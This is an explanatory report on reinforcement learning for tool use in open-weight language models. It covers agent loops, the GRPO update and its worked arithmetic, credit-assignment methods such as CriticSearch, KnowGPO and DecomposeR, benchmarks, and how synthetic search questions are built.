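# Reinforcement learning for tool use in open-weight language models: methods, efficiency and the gap to proprietary systems

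## What open-weight models, agents and reinforcement learning are

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. By itself it can only write, but software can pass some of its text to tools, such as a search engine or a computer that runs code, and feed back the results. A model that works in this loop, using the results to decide its next step, is called an agent. Reinforcement learning is one way to train a model to do this well. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. Outside researchers mostly study this method on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The owners of proprietary models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude series, keep the parameters private.

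### What outsiders can do with a model

Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model writes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists release options ranging from models that no outsider can access to models whose weights, data and code anyone can use for any purpose. Proprietary models are towards the closed end of this range. Customers use them through an app or a programming interface (API), and some owners also let customers fine-tune a model through the API. The owner still holds the weights and can monitor how people use the model, change it or withdraw it.

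Outsiders can run an open-weight model on their own machines, keep their data there, study the model's internals and train it further. They can also remove its safeguards, and no one can recall the copies. Further training matters most for this report because reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so a researcher who wants full control of the process must have the weights.

"Open source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", although people often use it loosely for any model they can download. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the parameters, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Few large models come near this.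 K2-Horizon and Kimi K3 are both open-weight, since anyone can download their parameters, but they differ in what else was released. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) presents a family of six models that aims at full openness, released with their pre-training data, training logs, code and intermediate checkpoints. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published only the weights of Kimi K3, under a licence with conditions. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) notes that a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" rather than "open source".

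Permission to run a model is of limited use without the hardware. Willison reports that Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, and he found seven companies already renting out access to the model on the day he wrote. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, also note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise.

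Many of these models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a layer contains many parallel blocks ("experts") and a small router selects a few of them for each token. The memory a model needs depends on its total parameters, which include every expert, while the computation per token depends on its active parameters, which are those the token passes through. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of the older Mixtral model, which has 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters, with 16 of 896 experts used for each token.

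As of December 2026, the main open-weight developers in China are Moonshot AI (Kimi), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM) and MiniMax. The main developers elsewhere are NVIDIA (Nemotron), Google (Gemma), OpenAI (gpt-oss) and the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi (K2-Horizon).

### The agent loop

Suppose someone asks an agent how many arches are in the railway viaduct of the town where the designer of the Marrow Point lighthouse was born. (The places and people are invented.) The agent has the three tools that the K2 Team gave their search agent. `search` takes a query and returns five pages by default, each with a title, an address and a snippet. `fetch` returns the text of one page, up to a maximum length. `submit` hands in the answer.

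The model first writes a line of reasoning, "I need the designer first", and then a tool call, `search("Marrow Point lighthouse designer")`. The surrounding software pauses the model, runs the query and appends the reply to the text. One snippet reads "built in 1871 to plans by Ada Renwick". The model continues from the longer text and calls `search("Ada Renwick born")`. The reply covers two women of that name, a painter and an engineer. The model reasons that the engineer, who came from Tarnholm, is more likely to have designed a lighthouse, and calls `search("Tarnholm railway viaduct arches")`. The best snippet breaks off before the number, so the model calls `fetch` on that page, finds "seventeen arches" in the fourth paragraph, and ends with `submit("17")`.

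The model needed the first reply to write the second query, and the second reply to write the third. An early mistake also affects the later steps. If the model had followed the painter, its answer would have been wrong even if every later search had worked perfectly.

This complete attempt, including the model's text, its tool calls and the tools' replies, is called a rollout. The harness is the software around the model that provides descriptions of the tools, runs the calls, adds the replies to the model's context and determines when the attempt ends. The environment is what the tool calls access or change. In this example, it is a search engine and the pages it searches. For a coding agent, it is an isolated computer with a copy of a software project, and for a customer-service agent, it may be a database and a simulated customer.

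Everything in the rollout normally has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. Tool output fills most of it. When the K2 Team trained a search agent, tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average attempt, and the longest attempts reached the limit of a 96k-token window. Kimi K3 has a window of about a million tokens. A harness can also shorten or summarise the history so that the agent can continue, which is called context compaction. Moonshot AI used it in a test of web search once the history reached 300,000 tokens, although the window still had room.

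The harness is a separate product from the model, and the same weights can run in different harnesses, so a score on an agent test reflects both. For its published coding results, Moonshot AI ran Kimi K3 sometimes in its own harness, Kimi Code, and sometimes in Anthropic's Claude Code. It ran OpenAI's models in OpenAI's Codex.

### Three ways to obtain tool use

*Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods for getting a model to run this loop by whether instructions, examples or rewards drive the behaviour.

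Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The harness describes the tools in the model's instructions, perhaps with a worked example, and relies on the model's existing ability to follow instructions. Of the ways to add a new tool, prompting takes the fewest resources to set up, but Hu and colleagues list token use, delay, and unreliable behaviour on long tasks as drawbacks.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example attempts. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each token in its side of the example, given the text before it. People can write the examples, or a stronger model can generate them, in which case the method is a form of distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

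In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, and each attempt receives a numerical score called a reward. Training adjusts the model to increase this reward and doesn't require existing examples of good attempts.

Researchers had language models using tools well before 2025. In 2021 OpenAI's WebGPT sent queries to a real search engine and cited what it found. ReAct, in 2022, set the pattern for the prompted loop, in which a model writes out its reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Toolformer then had a model insert tool calls into its own training text, and ToolLLM extended supervised training to thousands of real programming interfaces. By 2024 researchers had begun turning to reinforcement learning over whole sequences of tool calls.

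Imitation falls short partly because good examples are scarce, as Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) note in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. A deeper difficulty is that the examples do not cover all the situations a model will encounter. A set of clean, successful searches does not show what to do after following the wrong Ada Renwick, yet a model in use will make such errors and have no example to copy. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing examples that contain mistakes. For some of its data, the K2 Team deliberately kept attempts with invalid tool calls, provided the environment had returned an error and the model had then recovered. Such examples still cover only the mistakes that whoever produced them happened to make.

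A model also copies the faults in its examples. The K2 Team found that early training data contained calls to undeclared tools, and the resulting model often invented tool calls. In one snapshot of their synthetic data, 9.2% of the examples referred to a "desired oververbosity" setting that appeared nowhere in the instructions, a habit of the models that had generated the text. Training on those examples would have taught the new model to respond to instructions its user never gave. Imitation also measures how closely a model matches the example rather than whether it succeeds, so a model that reached the answer of seventeen arches by a different, shorter route would score worse than one that repeated the example's detours.

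Imitation is still necessary, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already produces occasionally. If a model never forms a valid tool call, reinforcement learning has no valid calls to reinforce. The K2 Team trained on example attempts early, applied reinforcement learning afterwards, and finished their largest model with another round of supervised fine-tuning to fix remaining weaknesses, such as trouble with unfamiliar harness formats.

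### Why checkable outcomes mattered

Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly dealt with single answers. The model received a prompt and wrote one response, and a second model, trained on people's preferences between responses, scored it. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a decision problem with one step. An agent's problem has many steps. At step *t* the environment is in some state *s*ₜ, of which the agent sees only part (a few snippets, never the whole web), and the agent takes an action *a*ₜ, either plain text or a tool call, which may change the state. Training looks for parameters that make the expected value of

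Σₜ γᵗ R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

as large as possible, where R is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. R can include credit for partial progress, but often it is zero until the task ends.

An end-of-task reward is useful only if it is easy to compute, as it is for many tool-use tasks. The lighthouse question takes several searches to answer, but checking the answer takes one comparison, with a reward of 1 for "17" and 0 for anything else. Unit tests provide the reward for code, and the final contents of a database can provide it for office tasks. The task designer needs to know the right answer but not the searches that lead to it.

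This was decisive because of the volume of attempts. When the K2 Team trained its search agent, one batch held 2,048 attempts, 32 at each of 64 questions. People could not read and grade attempts of more than 50,000 tokens at that rate.

However, some results are easier to check than others. Even for short answers, the K2 Team used a language model as judge, because a correct answer can take several forms ("17", "seventeen arches"). For office documents, the judge checked the submitted files against a list of criteria, which leaves far more room for error than comparing an answer with a known one. A single score at the end also doesn't show which steps contributed to it, and the formula for updating the model has to account for this.

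### The benchmarks that recur

Agent benchmarks, like these training tasks, have a person or a program check the outcome. For BrowseComp, a test of web search, question writers started with a person, place or thing as the answer, then chose properties that together fit nothing else. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) reports that each writer also made sure that another person could not solve the question within ten minutes. A language model compares the short answers with the reference, and *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the same procedure for its own variant of the test.

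DeepSWE tests programming. The company Datacurve wrote its tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the public projects concerned. According to the research group Epoch AI, this makes it less likely that a model saw them in training. The reference solutions average 668 lines of code, according to Datacurve. Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line. Each task is a folder with an instruction, an environment and a test script, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many of the tests itself, briefly describes the remaining tests and the current versions on its *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* page.

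| Benchmark | What one task looks like | How it is scored |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (1,266 questions) | Name a short-lived 1990s television series from clues about the backgrounds of three of its actors | A judge model compares the answer with the reference; the score is the share correct |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools (2,500 questions) | Answer an expert-level question in mathematics, science or the humanities, with tools allowed | Share of answers that agree with the reference |
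| DeepSWE (113 tasks) | Make a substantial change to a real open-source project, without internet access | Hand-written programs test how the software behaves; the score is the share of attempts that pass |
| Terminal-Bench (89 tasks in version 2.1, 66 in 4.0 and 4.1) | Fit the peaks in a file of graphene measurements, using only a command line | A test script checks the result; the score is the share of tasks passed |
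| tau-bench family | Telecom (τ²): guide a simulated customer through a phone-service fault. Banking (τ³): find the right rule in a large knowledge base and carry out the request | Share of cases the agent resolves |
| GDPval | Do a piece of professional work from one of 44 occupations | In the GDPval-AA version, blind comparisons of two models' work produce an Elo rating |

An Elo rating, borrowed from chess, rises with wins and falls with losses. It has no maximum and is meaningful only relative to the other models in the same pool, so a GDPval-AA figure is not a percentage of tasks done.

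Scores also depend on which version of a test is used. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a harder set of tasks than 2.1, with different limits on time and computing power. Version 4.1 keeps the 66 tasks of 4.0 and changes only the programs that check them, so identical work can earn a different score.

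## How a model is updated from multi-step attempts

### The decision process

The agent's problem, with its states *s*ₜ, actions *a*ₜ and rewards, is a partially observable decision process. At step *t*, the agent sees only part of the state, called the observation *o*ₜ, such as five titles with snippets. After each action, the environment moves to a new state with probability P(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). Because one observation leaves out much of the state, the model bases its next action on the whole history *h*ₜ, which contains the question, its own earlier text and all the tools' outputs. Its policy π is the probability it assigns to each possible action given the history.

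In Zhang and colleagues' one-step problem for single answers, the prompt is the only state, the model sees all of it, and nothing outside the model affects the outcome. An agent's result also depends on what its tools return, and its early actions change which later actions are available.

The probability of a whole attempt is a product over its steps:

P(attempt) = Πₜ π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) × P(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *h*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

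Only the first factor depends on the model's parameters, θ. The second belongs to the environment. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms then vanish from the gradient, which is the direction in which to move the parameters. Training therefore needs no mathematical description of the search engine. The oldest method of this kind, REINFORCE (1992), follows the average of

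(R − *b*) Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

where R is the attempt's reward, *b* is a baseline, and ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) is the parameter change that most raises the probability of that action. If the attempt beat the baseline, every action in it becomes more likely. If it fell short, every action becomes less likely. The difference R − *b* is the advantage.

### Group relative policy optimization

The methods in common use differ largely in where the baseline comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard choice for language models, trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward from each point in the attempt. The critic is typically as large as the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic and compares several attempts at the same task with one another.

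For each task, the model makes G attempts with rewards R₁ to R_G. The advantage of attempt *i* is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + δ)

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Every token the model wrote in attempt *i* receives the same advantage. If all the attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the reward gives no direction for the update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an attempt's advantage depends entirely on its peers.

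Training then adjusts the parameters to raise the following objective, in the form that Hussain, Wu and Lu (2026), in *DecomposeR*, give for a search agent:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|Mᵢ|) Σₜ { min(ρᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ) − β Dᵢₜ } ]

From here on, *t* counts tokens rather than steps. The symbols are:

- E is the average over tasks and over the groups of attempts the model makes at them.
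- Mᵢ is the set of positions in attempt *i* where the model wrote the token, and |Mᵢ| is their number. The inner sum covers only these positions.
- ρᵢₜ = π_θ(yᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) / π_old(yᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) is the probability ratio. Here yᵢₜ is the token at position *t*, hᵢₜ is everything before it, π_θ is the model being updated and π_old is the version that made the attempts.
- clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) returns ρ if it lies between the two limits, and otherwise the nearer limit. A common value of ε is 0.2.
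- Dᵢₜ = *q* − log *q* − 1, with *q* = π_ref(yᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) / π_θ(yᵢₜ | hᵢₜ), estimates how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model π_ref, usually its own starting point. It is zero where the two agree. The constant β sets the strength of this penalty, and is often as low as 0.001.

Generating attempts takes a lot of compute, so trainers usually divide one batch among several updates. At the first update, the two versions of the model are identical and every ratio is 1. Later updates still use attempts generated by the earlier version, and ρ corrects for the difference.

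Clipping limits how far a single batch can move any token's probability. Suppose the old model gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the attempt succeeded. The objective pushes that probability up until the ratio of new to old reaches 1.2, at 0.36. Beyond that point the clipped term is constant, so the push stops. In a failed attempt, the downward push stops at 0.24. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms keeps the push in place when a token's probability has moved the wrong way, so training can still correct it.

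The restriction to Mᵢ is called token masking. The tools' replies stay in the history and affect what the model writes next, but the model did not write them. Without the mask, a successful attempt would train the model to produce the snippets it had read. Tool output makes up most of a search agent's attempt, so most of the update would come from text that other people wrote.

### A worked example

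Suppose the model tries the viaduct question eight times and two attempts end with the correct answer, 17. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (Some programs divide by G − 1 when computing the spread, which gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

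Now suppose all eight attempts begin with the same search for the lighthouse's designer. Five then follow the painter called Ada Renwick and fail. The other three follow the engineer. Two of these open the page about the viaduct and find the number, while the third guesses from the truncated snippet. The table shows the total advantage each piece of text receives across the group, assuming this is the first update and the attempts are of equal length.

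| Text | In successes | In failures | Sum of advantages | Effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the lighthouse's designer | 2 | 6 | 0 | none |
| Reasoning that picks the engineer | 2 | 1 | +2.89 | up |
| Reasoning that picks the painter | 0 | 5 | −2.89 | down |
| Call that opens the viaduct page | 2 | 0 | +3.46 | up |
| Guess from the broken-off snippet | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | down |
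| Snippets and page text | 2 | 6 | masked | none |

Comparing the attempts identified the two decisions that mattered, even though the reward covered only the final answer. This worked because the attempts shared their early steps and then diverged at a few clear points. The update wrongly pushed down the correct choice of person in the third engineer attempt by 0.58, along with the bad guess, but two other attempts happened to outweigh this error.

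### Search-R1, an early reference case

In March 2025 it was still unclear whether a reward for the final answer alone could teach a model to search. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The search tool, small by later standards, covered a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returned three passages per query. The model could take at most four actions. The instructions specified how to mark reasoning, queries and the answer, and allowed the model to search whenever it lacked knowledge, but did not recommend a particular way to solve the problem.

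The reward was 1 if the answer matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. The team trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and tested on those two datasets and five others. Four of the seven datasets contain multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. The main runs used PPO, with GRPO as a comparison.

The table shows the exact-match rates that Jin and colleagues measured, averaged over the seven datasets. Where they trained both a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the table shows the better score.

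| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly, no search | 0.181 | 0.134 |
| Search-o1 (prompted search during reasoning) | 0.206 | 0.255 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.207 | 0.176 |
| IRCoT (prompted, alternating reasoning and search) | 0.239 | 0.181 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.276 | 0.229 |
| One search with the question, then an answer | 0.304 | 0.270 |
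| Search-R1 | 0.431 | 0.325 |

The 7B Search-R1 model scored about 13 percentage points above the best baseline, and the 3B model scored between 5 and 6 points above it. The 14B model scored 0.479, against 0.357 for the best baseline. At 7B, the baselines that used only search or only reinforcement learning both scored well below Search-R1, so neither method alone explains its result. One example question in the paper is where the singer behind a perfume called Curious was born. The model trained without search guessed Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 looked up the perfume, found Britney Spears, looked up her birthplace and answered McComb, Mississippi.

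Masking the retrieved passages, so that they don't count in the update, raised the 7B base model's average from 0.343 to 0.431 and the 3B base model's from 0.262 to 0.303. Masking has since become a routine part of training search agents. *ReSearch* (2025), a parallel project from the same month, used GRPO to train models to search, also without example reasoning steps.

The choice between PPO and GRPO had a less consistent effect. GRPO learned faster in all the runs and scored slightly higher for three of the four 3B and 7B models. For the 7B base model, however, GRPO scored 0.350, compared with 0.431 for PPO, and its reward eventually collapsed.

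Search-R1 is now mainly of historical interest. When Hussain and colleagues compared research agents in 2026, its 7B version scored 9.7 on DeepResearchBench, which tests the writing of long reports with citations. The newer Qwen3-8B, given a search tool, scored 34.4. Search-R1 was at a disadvantage because it had learned to give answers of a few words, but the comparison also indicates how narrow its original task was.

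### Why one final reward is a weak signal

A few attempts were enough to isolate the decisions that mattered in the worked example, but this is much harder in longer tasks. GRPO raises the probability of every tool call in a successful attempt, even if only five of the 30 were useful, and lowers the probability of every call in a failed one, even if 29 were sensible and a single misreading caused the failure. These errors would average out over very many attempts, because useful steps occur more often in successes. But each attempt supplies only one number, however long it is, and long attempts seldom repeat one another's steps closely enough to compare. Deciding how much each step contributed is called the credit assignment problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of the subject, finds that the problem becomes more severe as attempts become more complex.

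*CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the final reward measures the quality of single steps. Twelve people rated each search in 20 attempts, and the researchers compared several automatic scores with these ratings. The attempt's final reward, used as the score for every search, agreed least with the human ratings. Judgments of each search by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with them about 80% of the time. Another method restarted from each step, made ten new attempts and averaged their results. It agreed with the ratings about as well as a 7B model's judgments did, but needed far more computation.

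### Scoring individual searches

*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version of GRPO, already present in the original work, that rewards each intermediate step and gives every token the sum of the normalised rewards that follow it. For a search agent, the difficulty is obtaining those step rewards, which three recent methods do in different ways.

In CriticSearch, a second language model reads each finished attempt together with the correct answer and labels each search good or bad. A bad search gets a step advantage of 0, and the good ones share a total of 1 equally. The final advantage is 0.25 times the step advantage plus 0.75 times the usual group advantage. If two searches in a failed attempt from the worked example were good, each would receive 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.58 = −0.31, and each bad search would receive −0.43. The method therefore reduces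 the penalty on good searches in failed attempts but does not remove it.

Even this mild correction from the critic raised Qwen2.5-7B's average exact-match score on four multi-hop datasets from 35.3% to 38.4%. Hiding the correct answer from the critic reduced the score to 36.6%, so just over half of the gain depended on that information. A larger critic, with 30 billion parameters, raised the 3B model's average from 34.3% to 36.5% but lowered the 7B model's to 37.7%. That fall came entirely from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, so it may be chance.

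The critic uses memory and usually makes each training step slower. With a critic the same size as the model, a step took 79.5 seconds for the 3B model, compared with 68.4 seconds for Search-R1. The 7B model's steps were slightly faster than Search-R1's (110.9 seconds, compared with 114.7), which Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute to fewer redundant searches. The 30B critic raised the 7B model's step time to 140.8 seconds.

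*KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that long attempts rarely repeat the same steps. It breaks each training question into the facts needed to answer it. For the viaduct question, these would be the designer, the designer's birthplace and the number of arches. After every search, a language model checks which of these facts the results have established. Two attempts that have found the same facts count as being in the same position, even if they used different queries and read different pages. The method compares the searches made from that position by how many new facts each one adds. This comparison makes up 30% of the advantage, and the usual comparison of final results makes up the rest.

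Grouping by facts makes far more comparisons possible. In 5,922 sampled attempts, 97.8% of steps shared a position with at least one other step. Matching steps by the similarity of the retrieved text, as the earlier method GiGPO does, reduced the figure to 51.8%.

The table below gives their results for Qwen3-8B. Xbench is a set of search questions with two editions, BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and GAIA tests general assistants (the table covers its text-only part). Each figure is the percentage of answers GPT-4o judged correct, averaged over three runs.

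| Training | Xbench-2505 | Xbench-2510 | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 31.1 |
| GRPO | 46.0 | 34.0 | 32.9 | 35.0 |
| KnowGPO, step comparison weighted 0% | 45.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| GRPO plus reward for new facts, no grouping | 47.0 | 34.0 | 34.6 | 37.8 |
| KnowGPO, step comparison weighted 30% | 48.0 | 36.0 | 38.8 | 40.2 |

KnowGPO beats GRPO by 2.0 to 5.9 points, and most of the average gain appears only when grouping is added to the reward for new facts. With a weight of zero, as in the third row, KnowGPO's formula reduces to ordinary GRPO, so the second and third rows should differ only by chance. They differ by about one point on three tests and by six on Xbench-2510. The two-point gains on Xbench are therefore weak evidence, while those on BrowseComp-ZH and GAIA are more convincing.

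Checking the facts took 356 seconds per training round, compared with 2,574 seconds for generating the attempts. The checks can run during the next round of attempts, so they add almost no waiting time, but the checking model, DeepSeek-V3.2, still costs money to run. The method also needs at least one successful attempt at each question to build its list of facts, so it can't be used on questions that the model and its helpers cannot yet solve, or on open-ended tasks that have no fixed list of facts.

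Both methods assume that a step's score should go to that step. Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, tested the assumption directly. They built 14,000 questions with known supporting passages and trained Qwen3-4B in several ways on the same data. Their measure was F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, averaged over seven question-answering datasets:

| Where the credit for finding evidence goes | F1 |
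|---|---|
| Nowhere (final answer only) | 51.25 |
| Into the attempt's total reward | 52.64 |
| To searches in other attempts, at random | 52.22 |
| To the search that found the evidence | 54.34 |

Most of the benefit disappeared when Huang and colleagues shuffled the credit between attempts while keeping the total amount the same. Putting the credit in the right place therefore accounts for about two of the three points gained. They had used these seven datasets to guide development, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

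Credit for searching improved the model's ability to find evidence but barely changed how well it used what it found. On 1,200 separate questions, it retrieved 32.0% of the required evidence on average, up from 27.5%. When the two models had found the same share of the evidence, their answers were about equally good.

### Rewarding the plan

Some tasks, such as writing a research report, have no short answer to check. A report can fail because the agent investigated the wrong things or because it wrote up good material badly, and a single score does not separate the two. Hussain and colleagues' DecomposeR has the model first write its plan as a graph. Some nodes are searches, others combine the results of several searches, and the last node produces the report. The model revises the plan once after seeing the search results.

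Training has two stages. The planner learns first, from a reward that never looks at the report. An invalid graph scores zero. For a valid one, the score is

0.4 × coverage + 0.3 × search quality + 0.3 × structure

Coverage measures how closely the plan's wording matches a list of points that a good report should address. Search quality rewards relevant queries that do not duplicate each other. Structure rewards plans that draw on several branches and reuse evidence across them. In the second stage, the planner stays fixed while the model learns to carry out the plans and write the reports.

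The researchers compared this with training both roles at once on a single score for the final report. With Qwen3-8B, the two-stage version scored 41.8 against 37.1 on DeepResearchBench, 42.0 against 38.3 on HealthBench and 71.4 against 66.9 on ResearchQA-Mini. The two versions differ in both training order and rewards, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. In a second test, GPT-4.1 wrote all the reports so that only the plans differed. Plans from the two-stage planner still led by 2.3 to 3.9 points, so better planning explains a good part of the difference.

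The result depends heavily on the details of the reward. Without the structure term, the DeepResearchBench score fell to 34.1, below the model's score of 36.3 before any reinforcement learning. The method also needs a strong model to write a list of points for every training question in advance, and the second stage needs a judge model. The agent cannot change its plan once it has begun writing, even if the early sections reveal a gap. Hussain and colleagues kept this limit because longer cycles of replanning would bring back the credit problem.

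### How training becomes unstable

Step rewards can also keep a run from collapsing. In the CriticSearch experiments, training on the final reward alone broke down after about 400 steps. The updates grew abnormally large, the model drifted from its reference version and its accuracy dropped. With the critic, training continued and accuracy kept rising. Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to a noisy reward signal, which credits useless searches when the attempt happens to succeed and so steadily pushes the model towards strange behaviour. They reported scores from the last checkpoint before a collapse, so some of the critic's three-point gain may come from longer training.

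Comparing attempts within a group can add to the instability. In Search-R1's GRPO experiments on the 7B base model, runs with larger groups learned faster but were more likely to collapse. The average score was 0.410 with one attempt per question, 0.363 with three and 0.350 with five. With one attempt there is no group to compare, and the method reduces to REINFORCE. This result comes from one model and one set-up, and it goes against the usual expectation that a larger group gives a more reliable baseline. The ratios ρ also move further from 1 when training uses stale attempts, made by a version of the model several updates old.

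Long outputs add the risk that one small error decides the whole score. DecomposeR's writing stage at first gave zero to any attempt with a formatting mistake, even one near the end of a long report. Suppose five attempts score between 0.50 and 0.70 in even steps and a sixth gets zero for a missing bracket. The sixth has an advantage of −2.15, so the update makes every sentence in it less likely. The zero also widens the group's spread, which leaves a difference in advantage of only 0.86 between the best and worst of the other five. If the sixth attempt instead receives 0.30 for its completed sections, that difference rises to 1.55, and the differences in quality among the five have more effect on the update. Hussain and colleagues introduced this kind of partial credit after the zeros destabilised their early runs.

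## Where training tasks, environments and rewards come from

Training an agent takes thousands of tasks, and a usable task has three parts: an instruction, a place to act and a way to check the result. For the viaduct question, these are the question itself, a search engine and the stored answer "17". For a programming task, they are a description of a bug, a computer with a copy of the software project, and tests that fail until the bug is gone. Developers can take each part from the real world or make it artificially. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on DeepSeek's model of that name, lists what they chose for 85,267 agent tasks:

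| Kind of task | Number | Place to act | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | real | synthetic |
| Programming | 24,667 | real | from existing sources |
| Problems solved by running code | 5,908 | real | from existing sources |
| General tool use | 4,417 | synthetic | synthetic |

Public software projects contain millions of bug reports with matching fixes, which developers can turn into programming tasks. Hard search questions with reliable answers are much rarer. People wrote the questions for BrowseComp, and companies such as Mercor pay experts to write other kinds of task, but writing tasks by hand is slow and expensive, so developers generate most search questions automatically.

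### Building a hard search question

The usual method starts from known facts and works backwards to a question. The viaduct example, with some further invented details, shows the steps:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Gather linked facts | Ada Renwick designed the Marrow Point lighthouse, built in 1871. She came from Tarnholm. Tarnholm's railway viaduct has seventeen arches. |
| Write a first version | How many arches are in the railway viaduct of the town where the designer of the Marrow Point lighthouse was born? |
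| Obscure the clues | An engineer who shared her name with a painter designed a lighthouse completed in the early 1870s. How many arches are in the railway viaduct of her home town? |
| Confirm that one answer exists | A second lighthouse, from 1873, also fits, and leads to a viaduct with nine arches. Adding that the engineer's lighthouse stands on a headland rules it out. |
| Test the difficulty | A model without search never answers correctly in eight attempts. An agent with search succeeds three times in eight. Keep the question. |

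*WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025) and *WebExplorer* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gather the facts in different ways. WebSailor starts with a rare entity from Wikidata, a public database of facts. A program searches the web for information about it and adds related people, places and things to a graph. It then chooses at random between expanding a new entity and returning to an earlier one, and repeats this until the graph reaches a set size. Returning to earlier entities connects the facts in several directions, whereas always moving forward would produce a simple chain that an agent could follow one link at a time. Each question uses a sample of the graph. WebExplorer builds no explicit graph and instead gives a language model a starting entity from Wikipedia and three example questions from BrowseComp. The model then searches and browses until it has enough material for a question.

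Both methods then make the clues vaguer. WebSailor might replace an exact date with "in the early 2010s", or a market share with "less than 1%". WebExplorer rewrites each question five times. In one example, the first version names Manchester United and mentions that a player died at 44. The final version calls the club a "First Division giant" and omits the player's age, but the answer, the minute of a winning goal, stays the same. Across the dataset of about 40,000 questions, this rewriting reduced the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet from 86.6% to 67.1% and raised its average number of tool-calling turns from 7.9 to 9.9.

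Vague clues may fit several answers, so lower accuracy doesn't prove that a question has become harder in a useful way. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 47.3% of the WebSailor questions correctly, and Li and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to ambiguity. They guarantee that the stored answer satisfies the clues, but not that it is the only one that does. Even this guarantee seems to fail in one of their two published examples, which asks for a piece of music associated with a South American capital but gives the answer as "the Rue de Rivoli", a street in Paris. In training, a wrong or ambiguous answer key penalises good attempts.

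Later developers added a separate check. For DeepSeek-V3.2, several differently configured agents answer each question, and another agent with search tools verifies all the answers. The developers keep a question only if the stored answer is right and every other answer is wrong, which removes many easy questions as well as ambiguous ones. *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), the report on Z.ai's model, describes a similar check on questions built from more than two million web pages. An agent collects candidate answers from earlier attempts and rejects the question if it finds that more than one is correct. Neither check can detect an alternative correct answer that no agent found.

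Very easy questions waste computing power, because GRPO needs a mix of successes and failures in each group. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, about two thirds of its groups of eight attempts will contain no failures. Before training, Li and colleagues drop any question that the model solves in all eight attempts. The GLM-5 Team removes questions that a model without tools answers correctly even once in eight attempts, then those that an early search agent solves within a few steps.

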